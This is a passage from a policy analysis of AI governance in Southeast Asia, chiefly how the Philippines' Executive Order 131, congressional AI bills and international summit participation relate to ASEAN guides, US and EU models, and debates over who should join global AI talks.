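Soft law suits a region whose members have such different capacities. If ASEAN required every member to set up an AI regulator, Timor-Leste might have to either block the rule or create a regulator that existed mainly on paper. With a voluntary guide, Singapore can go ahead and others can follow when they have the staff. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that even the digital economy agreement reflected members' different levels of readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026).

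Voluntary texts are also quicker to write than binding ones. ASEAN extended its AI guide to cover generative AI in 11 months, while the digital agreement took several years to negotiate. Detailed binding rules drafted at the start of those negotiations might have been out of date by the time they took effect. Setting up even a voluntary institution takes longer than writing a voluntary text, as the safety network shows.

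The main objection is that people's protection depends on where they live. AECVCCI's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (2026) notes that members adopt and enforce the guides at their own discretion and as their capacities allow. Vietnam has had an AI law since March 2026, so people there can appeal to it when an AI system treats them badly, while people in Laos may have only a guide that companies are free to ignore. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues for binding regional rules and describes the present situation as a governance gap with fragmented regulation.

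There is little evidence of how widely members and companies use the guides. Brunei drew on the 2024 guide for a national one, as ASEAN intended. But ASEAN does not seem to count how many companies follow either guide, although it tracks other commitments. For example, it reported that members had completed 87.4% of their previous economic plan by the end of 2025. A similar count for AI would cost little and would show whether soft law is working.

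The case for binding rules is much stronger for scam centres than for most uses of AI. Weak rules on AI in lending in Laos mainly harm borrowers there, but if Laos does little about scam centres, people in Manila and Sydney lose their savings, and groups driven out of other countries can move in. ASEAN already accepts binding commitments on trafficking and extradition for similar reasons. It could add a duty for AI companies and online platforms to preserve evidence when police in any member state ask for it, and leave testing methods and company ethics to the guides.

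*Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore, which takes over as chair in 2027, wants to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) adds that it plans to continue the Philippines' work on small firms. Singapore has more AI specialists than most members and has already supplied the templates for both guides. Members with fewer specialists will need to take part early if they want the next common text to suit their ministries too.

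## How the Philippines turns international frameworks into national policy

ASEAN lets its members decide whether and how to use its guides. The Philippines made its biggest decision so far on 12 November 2026, when President Marcos signed Executive Order 131, which adopts a national framework for governing AI and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council. By then the country had spent three years in international talks on AI safety, starting at Bletchley Park. Philippine AI policy contains many foreign ideas, but those with a recognisable source mostly come from publicly available American and European texts. The influence of the international processes in which the Philippines took part is much harder to see.

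### Executive Order 131

The council reports directly to the president, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council* (2026). Its chair is the Executive Secretary, one of the president's most senior aides. The vice-chair is the secretary of the Department of Economy, Planning and Development (DEPDev), which drafted the framework. According to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026), the council's job is to coordinate, facilitate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI projects.

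Several departments had long been writing AI policy separately, and none could give orders to the others. On paper, this choice of chair addresses that problem, because the Executive Secretary speaks for the president and can settle disputes between departments. But the Executive Secretary also has to deal with most other government business, so much of the council's daily work may fall to DEPDev, whose expertise is in economic planning rather than testing AI.

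Newsbytes.PH lists four areas in the framework. The names are broad, but each suggests a fairly clear kind of work:

- **Ethics and principles** would tell agencies what they should aim for, such as fairness or human oversight.
- **Standards and assurance** would cover how to check that a system does what its supplier promises.
- **A risk-based policy toolkit** would let agencies apply stricter measures to more dangerous uses. A system that screens welfare claims would need more care than one that sorts email.
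- **Enabling resources** would include skilled staff, data and computing power.

International work on AI safety could help most with standards and assurance. The council could adopt the testing guidance that the network of AI safety institutes published in July, then require tests in Tagalog and Cebuano for systems the government buys.

An executive order binds government departments, but new crimes and fines for private companies generally require an act of Congress, as does funding for the council's work. A later president can also revoke the order, and Marcos's term ends in June 2028.

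#### What the government wants from the framework

Officials have presented the framework mainly as a way to get more out of AI. In September, planning secretary Arsenio Balisacan said it would cover education, health and public infrastructure, speed up government procedures and help fight corruption. Marcos had asked for changes to make it "more workable and flexible", according to the Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*.

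The draft had looked more cautious in April. BusinessMirror's *Governance framework on AI soon out–DepDev* (2026) reported four policy directions: protecting national interests and sustainability, making innovation easier, putting people first, and ensuring privacy, security and accountability. The draft covered every stage from choosing a problem for an AI system to retiring the system, including testing and monitoring. DEPDev identified cybersecurity threats, ethical concerns, intellectual property and the environmental impact of data centres among the risks.

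Only the first of those four risks overlaps much with the warnings in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The four do not include biological weapons or loss of control. The choice is defensible for a government that cannot test frontier models, and the Bletchley Declaration allows it. But it also suggests that three years of talks about severe risks had little effect on the government's domestic priorities.

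The president's press officer, Claire Castro, said that the order aims to make AI use responsible, safe and ethical, with enough protection to keep the public's trust. Docot (2026), in *Castro*, reports that she also hoped Filipinos would remain hospitable "even if the entire citizenry becomes tech-savvy", a local concern that no summit declaration mentions.

### Whether international talks led to the order

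In February 2025, a research department of the House of Representatives recommended an executive order to govern AI until Congress passed a law. The recommendation included a council to coordinate the government's work. BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation* names Ephraim Valenzuela as the recommendation's author. Marcos's later order closely follows this proposal.

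Foreign experience also played some part. In June 2025, Marcos told the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) to lead research on AI policy, including "international benchmarking", according to the Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang pushes for responsible AI use, warns vs disinformation ahead of SONA*. A month later, *Shaping the future responsibly* (2025), published on Batapa-Sigue's website, proposed a national AI standards council, a mechanism for assessing risks, and a law on digital accountability. The proposal grew out of a course that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, held in the Philippines, though a training course is a less prestigious form of participation than a seat on an international panel.

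Comparing the Philippines with its neighbours is a better test of whether participation matters. Vietnam was not at Bletchley Park, cannot nominate anyone to the safety report's panel and did not sign the New Delhi Declaration. Yet it has a comprehensive AI law that places duties on developers and users according to the harm a system might do. Malaysia did not sign in New Delhi either, but AECVCCI notes that it set up a national AI office in 2024 and is drafting a bill. The Philippines signed at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi, but Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* pointed out that in April 2025 the country still had no AI law or regulatory policy from the executive.

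The comparison shows that a country can write AI rules without attending the talks, and that years of attendance don't always lead to rules. It doesn't prove that the talks were useless, because Vietnam's one-party state can pass laws more easily than the Philippines can.

The Philippine privacy regulator, the National Privacy Commission, also started early, issuing guidelines in 2024 on how the Data Privacy Act applies to AI. They require transparency, human oversight, safeguards against automated discrimination, and records that show compliance. The lawyer Edsel Tupaz outlined them in a presentation to a government research institute, *Managing AI Risks and Harms from Advanced AI Systems* (Tupaz, 2025). The country's current member of the safety report's panel, who was probably a deputy commissioner at the regulator, joined only after July 2025, so in this case the domestic expertise came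 before the seat on the panel.

### The earlier strategy and the bills in Congress

The Department of Trade and Industry published the Philippines' first national AI strategy in 2021 as a roadmap for building an AI industry, with plans for digital infrastructure and training, according to Fulcrum. The department later wrote a second version and set up a research centre. The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) now leads the strategy, and the centre has moved to the education department.

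In February 2025, the planning agency NEDA, which became DEPDev that April, published its *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence*. The note covered obstacles to adoption, existing projects and priorities, and treated ethics and governance as issues that cut across all of these. Executive Order 131 gives ethics and governance their own framework, under DEPDev.

Members of Congress had filed at least 50 bills and resolutions on AI by June 2026, according to AECVCCI, but Congress has not settled on a law. The main regulatory proposals would put different bodies in charge. *House Bill No. 13* would create a council, and *HB 00057* would create a bureau in the ICT department. Two other proposals, listed by the law firm Morrison Foerster, would create a commission and a development authority.

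| Proposed body | Main contents of the bill | Closest foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine Council on AI | Roles for existing agencies; penalties for prohibited acts | No single one |
| Bureau of AI Systems, in the ICT department | AI bill of rights; registration, audits and risk classes | United States for the name, EU for the risk classes |
| National AI Commission | Rules on developing and using AI; promotion of ethical innovation | No single one |
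| AI Development Authority, attached to DOST | Banned practices; stricter duties for high-risk systems | EU |

If any of these bills passed, Congress would have to decide what happens to the council that Marcos has just created. Martin Romualdez, who co-authored House Bill 13, had promised ASEAN a legal framework based on Philippine legislation before the Philippines had passed such a law.

### Three borrowed ideas

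#### A bill of rights for AI

House Bill 57 contains an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", and House Bills 2827 and 3195 list five rights that Filipinos should have in relation to AI. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) discusses how to make such a list work in a "downstream" country, one that mostly uses technology from elsewhere.

The name almost certainly comes from the United States. In October 2022, the White House published a nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* with five principles: safe systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, explanation, and access to a human alternative.

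House Bill 57 would add registration, audits and risk classes so that a regulator could enforce the rights. It would also add a right to "data sovereignty", which was not one of the American principles but is understandable for a country when foreign companies often hold its data. A Filipino whose records are on an American server could complain to the new bureau. The bureau could then act against the Philippine bank or hospital that sent the records there, but it would have much less power over the American company.

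#### Risk classes

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places strict duties on high-risk ones. The Philippine bill for an AI Development Authority does both, according to Morrison Foerster. These features probably come from the EU, either directly or through a country that had already copied them. Malaysian and Thai drafts also follow the EU closely.

Attaching the authority to DOST adapts the idea only slightly to Philippine institutions. The EU's rules depend on regulators in each member state and, for some products, on accredited outside bodies that examine an AI system before it is sold. If the Philippines adopted the risk classes without enough inspectors, a company could describe its hiring software as low-risk without anyone checking.

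Other tools are harder to trace. Registration, for example, might come from the EU, which planned a public database of high-risk systems, or from China, where companies have to file details of certain algorithms with the government. Philippine officials could also have thought of it themselves, since governments register many things.

#### Common principles

DEPDev said in April that its framework drew on global and regional models but would suit local conditions. The framework's emphasis on people, privacy, security and accountability matches ASEAN's 2024 guide, and Europa Press describes the order as in line with that guide. But the OECD's principles, which Tupaz recommends as a foundation, also include human rights, security and accountability. Almost every set of AI principles uses these terms, so they are poor evidence of which one the drafters used.

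ASEAN (2024) recommends that each organisation have a central, multidisciplinary body, such as an ethics board, to oversee AI, and that it assess a system's risks to decide how closely people should supervise it. The National AI Council has a similar role for the whole government, but presidents had been creating inter-agency councils long before AI.

#### A better adaptation

The clearest example of the Philippines adapting general principles to its own institutions is a joint circular of 9 June 2026 from the ICT department (DICT) and the Civil Service Commission. It sets governance, accountability and data protection rules for government agencies that develop or use AI. Agencies must also ensure that outside suppliers meet the same standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026).

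The Civil Service Commission already sets rules for government employees, so the circular doesn't depend on a new regulator. It also uses the government's power as a buyer, since a health agency that wants a chatbot can ask suppliers for evidence of safety before it signs a contract. Someone in each agency now has to apply the circular's principles, although the principles themselves may be much the same as those used elsewhere.

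### Copying laws for an industry the country does not have

Critics of the bills disagree with their basic approach. Ferrer (2026) argues in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* that Congress is trying to regulate an AI economy the country does not have. In the Inquirer article that AECVCCI also carried, Regina Carla Bayongan, Josh Huesca and Tupaz warn against copying foreign policies and controls into one "monolithic law". They would prefer studies of the country's risks, people who can enforce rules, and coordination between agencies. They cite Japan's AI law, which promotes the technology and sets basic principles, as a lighter alternative to the EU's.

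This criticism is strong against duties on developers of frontier models, since the Philippines has no such developers to regulate. It is weaker against rules on how AI is used. AECVCCI describes AI as already affecting Filipinos through hiring, credit scoring, content moderation and public services. Someone in Davao who is refused a loan, for example, needs an explanation from the lender wherever the software was made.

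Tupaz is a partner in a law firm and advises large technology companies, which tend to prefer flexible rules. That is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it, since much of what he recommends would mean more work for those companies' customers.

### An importer at the end of the supply chain

Tupaz describes the Philippines as an importer, end-user and consumer of AI, and only sometimes as a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts a system into service. The country offers developers a large market but has a weak bargaining position. His slides list it 67th of 83 countries in the Global AI Index, with a score of 5.9 out of 100, between Slovakia and Rwanda and last among ASEAN's six largest economies. The index combines 122 indicators covering areas such as investment, research and infrastructure. It is a reasonable guide to how much AI a country can build, but gives little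 indication of how well the country protects people who use AI.

Tupaz's main legal point is that Philippine organisations lack "meaningful privity" with the developers of advanced AI. Privity is the direct relationship between the parties to a contract, which usually lets them sue each other under it. Suppose a rural bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a company in Manila, which built it on an American model. If the chatbot reveals customers' account details, the bank can make a claim against the Manila company. That company may have agreed to the American developer's standard terms, which probably limit what it can recover from the developer. The customers have no contract with the developer for the model.

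A Philippine regulator can still act at the bank's end of this chain. The Data Privacy Act applies to the bank, and the privacy regulator recommends that organisations assess the effects on privacy before using such a system. Tupaz would add international standards for organisations that use AI, including the American NIST framework for managing AI risks and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. These suit an importer of AI because a bank can follow them without the developer's cooperation. However, a management standard mainly concerns the bank's procedures, so a bank could keep excellent records and still use a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in Cebuano.

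Tupaz also wants the Philippines to become an "active governance actor" despite its position. The country already belongs to one treaty that helps, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has been in force there since July 2018 and lets police ask other members for legal assistance in hacking and fraud cases. The convention was not written for AI, but it may do more for the victim of an AI-assisted scam than any of the summit declarations, because member governments have agreed to answer these requests.

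Balisacan has proposed another way to become less dependent, through what he calls "small AI", or local systems for particular problems in farming, education and health. A small model that identifies rice diseases could run on a provincial university's computers and would need testing only for that job. It would not replace the general chatbots that Filipinos already use, which present most of the risks in the international reports.

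### Local concerns and the international texts

AI could hurt the Philippine economy most directly through outsourcing, which Ferrer reports employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and made up 7.4% of the economy. The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel both cover AI's effects on work, but the panel's conflicting figures from the United States and Denmark do not show what will happen to call centres in Cebu, which could lose jobs to cheaper AI even if Danish offices hire as before. Philippine researchers could study this better than researchers elsewhere because they are close to the employers and workers.

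Existing Philippine rules protect people who work alongside AI, but not those who lose their jobs to it. In a 2024 opinion, for example, the privacy regulator allowed employers to use AI to analyse employees' calls if the monitoring is proportionate, open and only for coaching and improving performance. Employees may object to the monitoring.

Filipinos also label images and text that foreign companies use to train AI, so the country helps to build AI models as well as importing them. The safety report and the summit declarations focus more on people who use AI or compete with it than on these workers. Rules on pay and on exposure to disturbing material would matter more to data labellers than thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Philippines could set some of those rules itself, as long as the work stays in the country.

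International texts cover elections much better. The UN panel discusses the loss of a shared reality, the safety report covers manipulation, and ASEAN's expanded guide covers deepfakes. The presidential palace warned of disinformation before the president's annual address in 2025. But agreeing that deepfakes are dangerous is not enough to identify a fake recording of a candidate speaking Ilocano. By the next presidential election, in May 2028, the country will need people voters trust who can check such material within hours.

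Disasters get the least attention of these four concerns. India's offer to help ASEAN use AI in early warnings comes closest to what the Philippines needs. The safety report's category of malfunctions would include a late or wrong typhoon warning, but forecasters cannot learn from a general chapter on unreliable AI when to trust a model over a radar image. The most useful test would use past Philippine storms and measure whether people in the affected towns received a warning they could understand.

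### Pax Silica and dependence on the United States

The Philippine role in Pax Silica has more to do with supply than safety. The country mines nickel and assembles electronics, so it is a producer in that part of the supply chain as well as a customer. This gives it a little more bargaining power than Tupaz's account of imported software suggests. More than 50 companies are interested in a planned Pax Silica hub, according to a news item beside a reposted copy of BusinessMirror's article.

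Protesters near the American embassy in November objected to what the country would give up in exchange. Officials answered that the project is a major investment. That answers the economic objection if the jobs materialise, but it does not address the fears about military purposes and Indigenous peoples, or the question of who decides how to use the land. The Philippines can in principle leave the pact, but this would be more expensive after companies had built factories.

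Membership does not seem to give the Philippines any say over how American companies design or test their models. The government could seek some influence, for example by asking companies that want land or tax breaks to support safety tests in Philippine languages. A company whose factory depended on those benefits would find such a request harder to ignore than a line in a declaration.

Executive Order 119, also from 2026, classifies government data and requires sensitive material to be stored locally. In Newsbytes.PH's *New EO sets gov't data residency rules* (2026), the lawyer Russell Stanley Geronimo warned that data with American cloud companies may still be open to lawful demands from foreign authorities, wherever the servers are. The order therefore protects the government against some risks, such as losing access when a foreign data centre fails, but not necessarily against demands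 from a court in the United States, a close ally. To prevent American courts from obtaining the data, the government would have to use a provider outside American jurisdiction or hold the encryption keys itself.

### The people available for the work

The Philippines has a good number of institutions with a part in AI policy and few people who specialise in AI safety. Before Executive Order 131, AECVCCI described the government's efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. The main ones are:

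- **DEPDev**, which drafted the framework and holds the vice-chair of the council
- **DOST**, which leads the national strategy and research
- **DICT**, which runs AI programmes and wrote the rules for government use with the Civil Service Commission
- **the National Privacy Commission**, which applies the Data Privacy Act to AI
- **the education department**, which has issued guidelines for schools and runs its own AI research centre

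DOST opened a National AI Center for Research and Innovation on 26 February 2026, after a year in which its main AI programme trained more than 400 people. The centre combines computing power, research and governance work. According to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program*, many earlier projects were technically sound but faded because they relied on temporary money or particular teams. Franz de Leon, the director of the department's technology institute, said, "The challenge was never ambition. It was continuity." The country had a similar problem with continuity on the safety report's panel, where its seat was empty in July 2025. The new centre would be well suited to running tests in Philippine languages, if it gets staff for them.

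Outside government, AI Safety Diliman is the group most directly concerned with advanced AI. It works to reduce catastrophic risks, and its AI governance training programme brings together students, researchers and lawyers. A legislative researcher at the House of Representatives, an undergraduate in health sciences and Tupaz were among those who wrote its Inquirer article, and a researcher with links to Oxford supervised them. Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI safety, supports the group, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles its funding.

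This is another way international work on AI safety reaches the Philippines, and it doesn't require a government invitation. One risk is that foreign donors will choose what gets studied. The article shows little sign of this, since it is mostly about enforcement and coordination in Southeast Asia and barely mentions catastrophic risk. A group that depends on outside money may still find it easier to get funding to study rogue AI than to study call centres.

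The group called for studies of risk, technical staff and an agency or council to coordinate the work. Executive Order 131 created the council five months later, but the studies and staff will take longer. Tupaz's name appears on the supply-chain presentation, the Inquirer article and the essay on AI rights, a sign of both his energy and how few people are doing this work. A handful of permanent posts for testers and incident investigators, at the research centre or the privacy regulator, would cost far less than a data centre and would give the council specialists to consult.

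## The arguments over who should take part and how closely to align

Philippine AI policy depends on a few specialists, so the country must choose which international talks they attend. Researchers and governments disagree about how many countries these talks need to include, which risks to address first, and how closely countries should follow common rules. Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly dangerous AI capabilities will spread, which nobody can predict with confidence.

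### Small groups or wide membership

Only a few states have companies that build frontier models, so those states could reduce much of the danger at its source by agreeing on safety rules. A few governments also usually agree faster than a hundred. Adan, who favours wider membership, accepts that both arguments for small groups have merit.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, made a detailed proposal of this kind shortly before the Paris summit. They wanted to divide the summits into two tracks:

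- **Track 1** would negotiate on the most advanced AI. Countries could qualify through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent or work on regulation. Leading AI companies could attend as observers.
- **Track 2** would discuss how AI can serve the public, with a wider group of countries.

They argued that universal membership would make the focus less clear and agreement harder, and that poorer countries already took part in other bodies that deal with broader AI issues. Their provisional list for Track 1 had 15 countries and the European Union. China and India were the only developing countries on it, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country.

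Philippine officials in Track 2 could have discussed how AI might help the country's hospitals, but could not have helped negotiate safeguards for the models those hospitals use. Only Track 1 members could have hosted a summit. Velasco and colleagues wanted hosting to rotate between regions, but their Track 1 list included no country from Africa or Latin America. They also wanted governments to review the criteria periodically, so the list could have grown.

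Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object to arrangements in which poorer countries take no part or sign agreements that others have drafted. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly defines fair representation as having a real part in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards. Mottley told the UN General Assembly in September that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

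A supporter of small groups could reply that Barbados would gain more from a strict agreement written without it than from a weak one it helped write. But this assumes that a small group can reach a strict agreement.

#### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China build most frontier models, and their leaders discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups.

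The third meeting took place in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). When Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) appeared more than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work. The columnist Gideon Rachman concluded in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on nothing significant.

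Agreement was not easy even with only two parties, probably because they are rivals. Still, no larger forum could have set up an incident channel between them. If an AI agent in one country attacked the other's power grid, a quick call over that channel might prevent retaliation that would harm many other countries too.

García Herrero (2026) points out in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that those other countries have no part in the talks. The Philippines has more at stake than most, because it has a defence treaty with the United States and a territorial dispute with China. It would matter a great deal to the Philippines whether "involved" means that a person approves each strike or only switches the system on. Its government can ask the United States which meaning is intended, but it cannot ask the United States and China together.

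#### The case for inviting many countries early

In a 2023 piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, Adan mainly argues that rules only a few countries follow will probably fail eventually, because AI capabilities spread as development becomes cheaper and knowledge circulates. For example, if one country lets researchers publish software that helps people design biological weapons, people anywhere could use it. She also argues that countries are more likely to stay committed to rules they helped write, and that including more countries brings in expertise the leading AI countries lack.

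*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the need for global rules is perhaps the strongest argument for including developing countries. It compares AI to terrorism and cybercrime, where offenders can move or hide their location.

Supporters of small groups can reply that a group can start small and grow, as the global minimum tax did. Adan's examples of failure, the agreements on investment and counterfeit goods, are also less convincing than they seem, because opponents in rich countries did the most visible damage. France left the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests in Europe. Distrust among the excluded countries may also have contributed.

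Adan also warned that excluded countries might join rival coalitions, particularly China's. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 China was offering free AI to developing countries while the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. A month later, Brazil and Indonesia helped found the Shanghai organisation, although Britain had invited both to Bletchley Park and both nominate experts to the safety report. Early inclusion did not keep them out of a rival coalition, but it may help explain why they also stayed in the older processes.

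#### What each side assumes about the spread of AI

Supporters of small groups must assume that dangerous capabilities will stay with a few developers long enough for those developers' governments to agree and other countries to join later. Supporters of early inclusion must assume that these capabilities will spread sooner, or that persuading other countries takes so long that it must begin now. Both assumptions could be right for different capabilities.

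| Capability | What it requires | Who would need to follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars and many advanced chips | A few governments and companies |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Far fewer chips and some technical staff | Developers before release; most countries afterwards |
| Building some biological design tools | Relatively little computing power | Any country with capable researchers |

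Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, stress that even when a model is free to download, users still need chips and skilled staff. These requirements slow the spread of useful AI, especially in poorer countries. They hinder criminals less, since a gang that writes scam messages needs much less computing power than a national health service.

A small group therefore makes most sense for rules on training frontier models, and wide membership for rules on misuse. Velasco and colleagues instead put risks in one track and benefits in another, which would have left most countries out of negotiations on misuse, even though their own police would have to deal with it.

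### Frontier risks or present harms

Many critics think the focus on frontier models distracts from harm that AI is already doing. In the week of the Bletchley Park summit, Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that apocalyptic scenarios reflected the AI industry's interests and meant little to countries with more immediate problems. One such problem was a planned Google data centre in Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile. Residents opposed it because it was likely to use 169 litres of water per second during a severe drought. Other examples were Kenyan data labellers who earned less than $2 an hour and lithium mining that damaged wildlife habitats in South America.

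Chile is a high-income country, but it faces the same problem as many poorer ones. It was invited to the Bletchley summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, but that was not enough to get water use onto the agenda.

Some governments see caution as a threat to development. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN in September 2026, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Three years earlier, Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Cai and Guan write that many developing countries care more about uses such as agricultural early warnings, public health and digital identity than about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

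#### Safety as a condition for development

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that countries do not have to choose between safety and development. They say spending on safety can speed up adoption, because people use a technology when they trust it and investors prefer countries with predictable rules. Some of their examples support this argument better than others.

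In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. The attack shows how expensive weak security can be, but it happened before ChatGPT was released, so it is stronger evidence for hiring cybersecurity staff than for testing frontier models.

M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, spread widely in part because people trusted the institutions behind it. But the central bank allowed it to start in 2007, before Kenya had detailed rules on mobile money, so a minister could just as easily cite it in favour of regulating later.

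The Bataan nuclear power plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and has never produced electricity. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what can happen when a country imports technology without enough attention to local risks. The plant also sat idle for other reasons, including allegations of corruption, the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos Sr. and the Chernobyl disaster. The case still supports their argument fairly well, because the country paid for the plant before it had settled doubts about safety, including the risk of earthquakes.

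#### Risks that cross borders

A country can also have an interest in frontier safety without making it the top priority at home. A dangerous virus created with AI could reach Manila no matter where its creator lived or which company built the model. Poorer countries would probably suffer more because they have fewer hospital beds and less money for emergencies.

The Philippines can do little to make frontier models safer, and a peso spent fighting local fraud may protect more people than one spent studying loss of control. This argument concerns how a government spends its money more than which positions it supports. A government can put most of its staff and budget into addressing local harms and still support proposals at the UN for mandatory testing of frontier models.

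Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, held a similar middle position. He told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His concern is reasonable, because a slowdown that left existing models with a few rich buyers would preserve their advantage.

### Common standards or national rules

Common standards save money for companies and regulators. A company that has to pass ten different national tests may ignore the smallest markets. A Philippine software firm that meets a shared standard can sell abroad more easily. Regulators can also use each other's warnings more quickly if they define incidents the same way.

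Cai and Guan suggest that neighbouring countries recognise each other's trial results in five areas, including public health, education and cross-border payments. They also want countries to join together to buy cloud services and access to models, which would give small states more bargaining power.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, argued at the UN for national rules, defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" according to its own goals. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) argues that countries that make AI and those that only use it have fundamentally different interests, so governments cannot simply copy each other's rules.

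The African Union's AI strategy of 2024 shows how local priorities can change even a list of risks. Okolo and Raji describe its four categories:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and the water data centres use
- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access
- risks to African values, such as the loss of traditional knowledge

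An African ministry that relied only on the 2026 safety report's three groups of risks would have no obvious place for the first category.

Countries can also enforce their own rules against large foreign companies. In July 2024, Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million for violating local data protection law. It did not need an AI treaty or an AI law to do so. But according to the Tony Blair Institute, India told companies to get approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement after the companies objected. Barbados, with a much smaller market, would probably have even less leverage to insist on such a rule.

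Countries that use the same tests can still make their own decisions. For example, two countries can measure a chatbot's safety in the same way and disagree about whether a hospital should buy it.

Cai and Guan also propose that countries with few regulators introduce rules in phases. They would begin with basic data protection, transparent government purchasing, checks on the most important uses of AI, and training. They would then build local-language datasets and share testing tools with neighbours, and only later regulate high-risk systems in general. The plan is realistic about staffing, but there is a danger that people will use powerful models from the start while their government remains in the first phase for years.

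### A companion report led by developing countries

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed another way to combine common evidence with local priorities. It recommended that the New Delhi summit commission a "Global Majority-led" report, similar to the International AI Safety Report but centred on local concerns. The report would cover the harms and benefits of AI systems already in use, and ways to reduce the harms. The proposal lists disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data labelling as harms that are often poorly documented.

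The initiatives in the New Delhi Declaration do not include such a report. The closest is the Global AI Impact Commons, but it collects only successful uses of AI, which are half of what the report would cover.

A companion report would let researchers in developing countries write the text and choose its subjects, which they almost never do in the main report. A Philippine team could propose a chapter on voice fraud based on complaints to banks and the police. Governments could use the findings to decide which systems to buy and which studies to fund.

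Like the main report, a companion report would need local research to review, so the organisers would have to find money for new studies. A joint summary could help stop officials treating the main report as the one on safety and the companion as the one on development.

The UN scientific panel, appointed two months after the Oxford group made its proposal, covers many of the subjects proposed for a separate report, which has weakened the case for one. Developing countries could instead ask the panel for a regular brief on AI systems after their release. This would be cheaper than a separate report, but most of the panel's members come from rich countries.

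### Whether developing countries will act as a bloc

Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will soon become a united "third pole" in AI governance. These countries differ widely in their capabilities, as India and Fiji do, and in what they want from regulation. Some depend mainly on American cloud services, some depend on Chinese equipment and open models, and others follow European rules.

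The UN speeches in September support this view. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to their minerals, which give them bargaining power that many developing countries lack.

Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai and published their report for China's main AI conference. They describe Chinese proposals more warmly than American or European ones. But their doubts about a united Global South are more convincing because China often presents itself as part of one.

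They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and local-language data. The Oxford group similarly recommends coalitions based on shared needs rather than the usual North-South division. For example, the Philippines and India both have large outsourcing industries and could jointly study how AI affects call centres, even if they disagree about regulation.

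Developing countries can still unite over procedure. Their bloc of 134 countries negotiated over the UN scientific panel and got some of what it wanted. They can agree more easily that one co-chair should come from a developing country than on which AI systems to ban.

### What taking part can cost

The most obvious drawback of taking part is the time it takes officials. The UN Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the next AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Japan also wants to host a summit, and ASEAN and the international network hold their own meetings. A two-day meeting in New York can easily take a specialist two weeks, including preparation, travel and reports, and in that time they could grade several hundred chatbot answers in Tagalog instead.

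Countries can reduce their work by joining with others, but someone still has to coordinate a common position. Cai and Guan note that the countries that most need to act together are the least able to pay for it. Okolo and Raji recommend funds for travel and research, and regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo or Jakarta. A meeting in Jakarta would be much cheaper for the Philippines to attend than one in Geneva.

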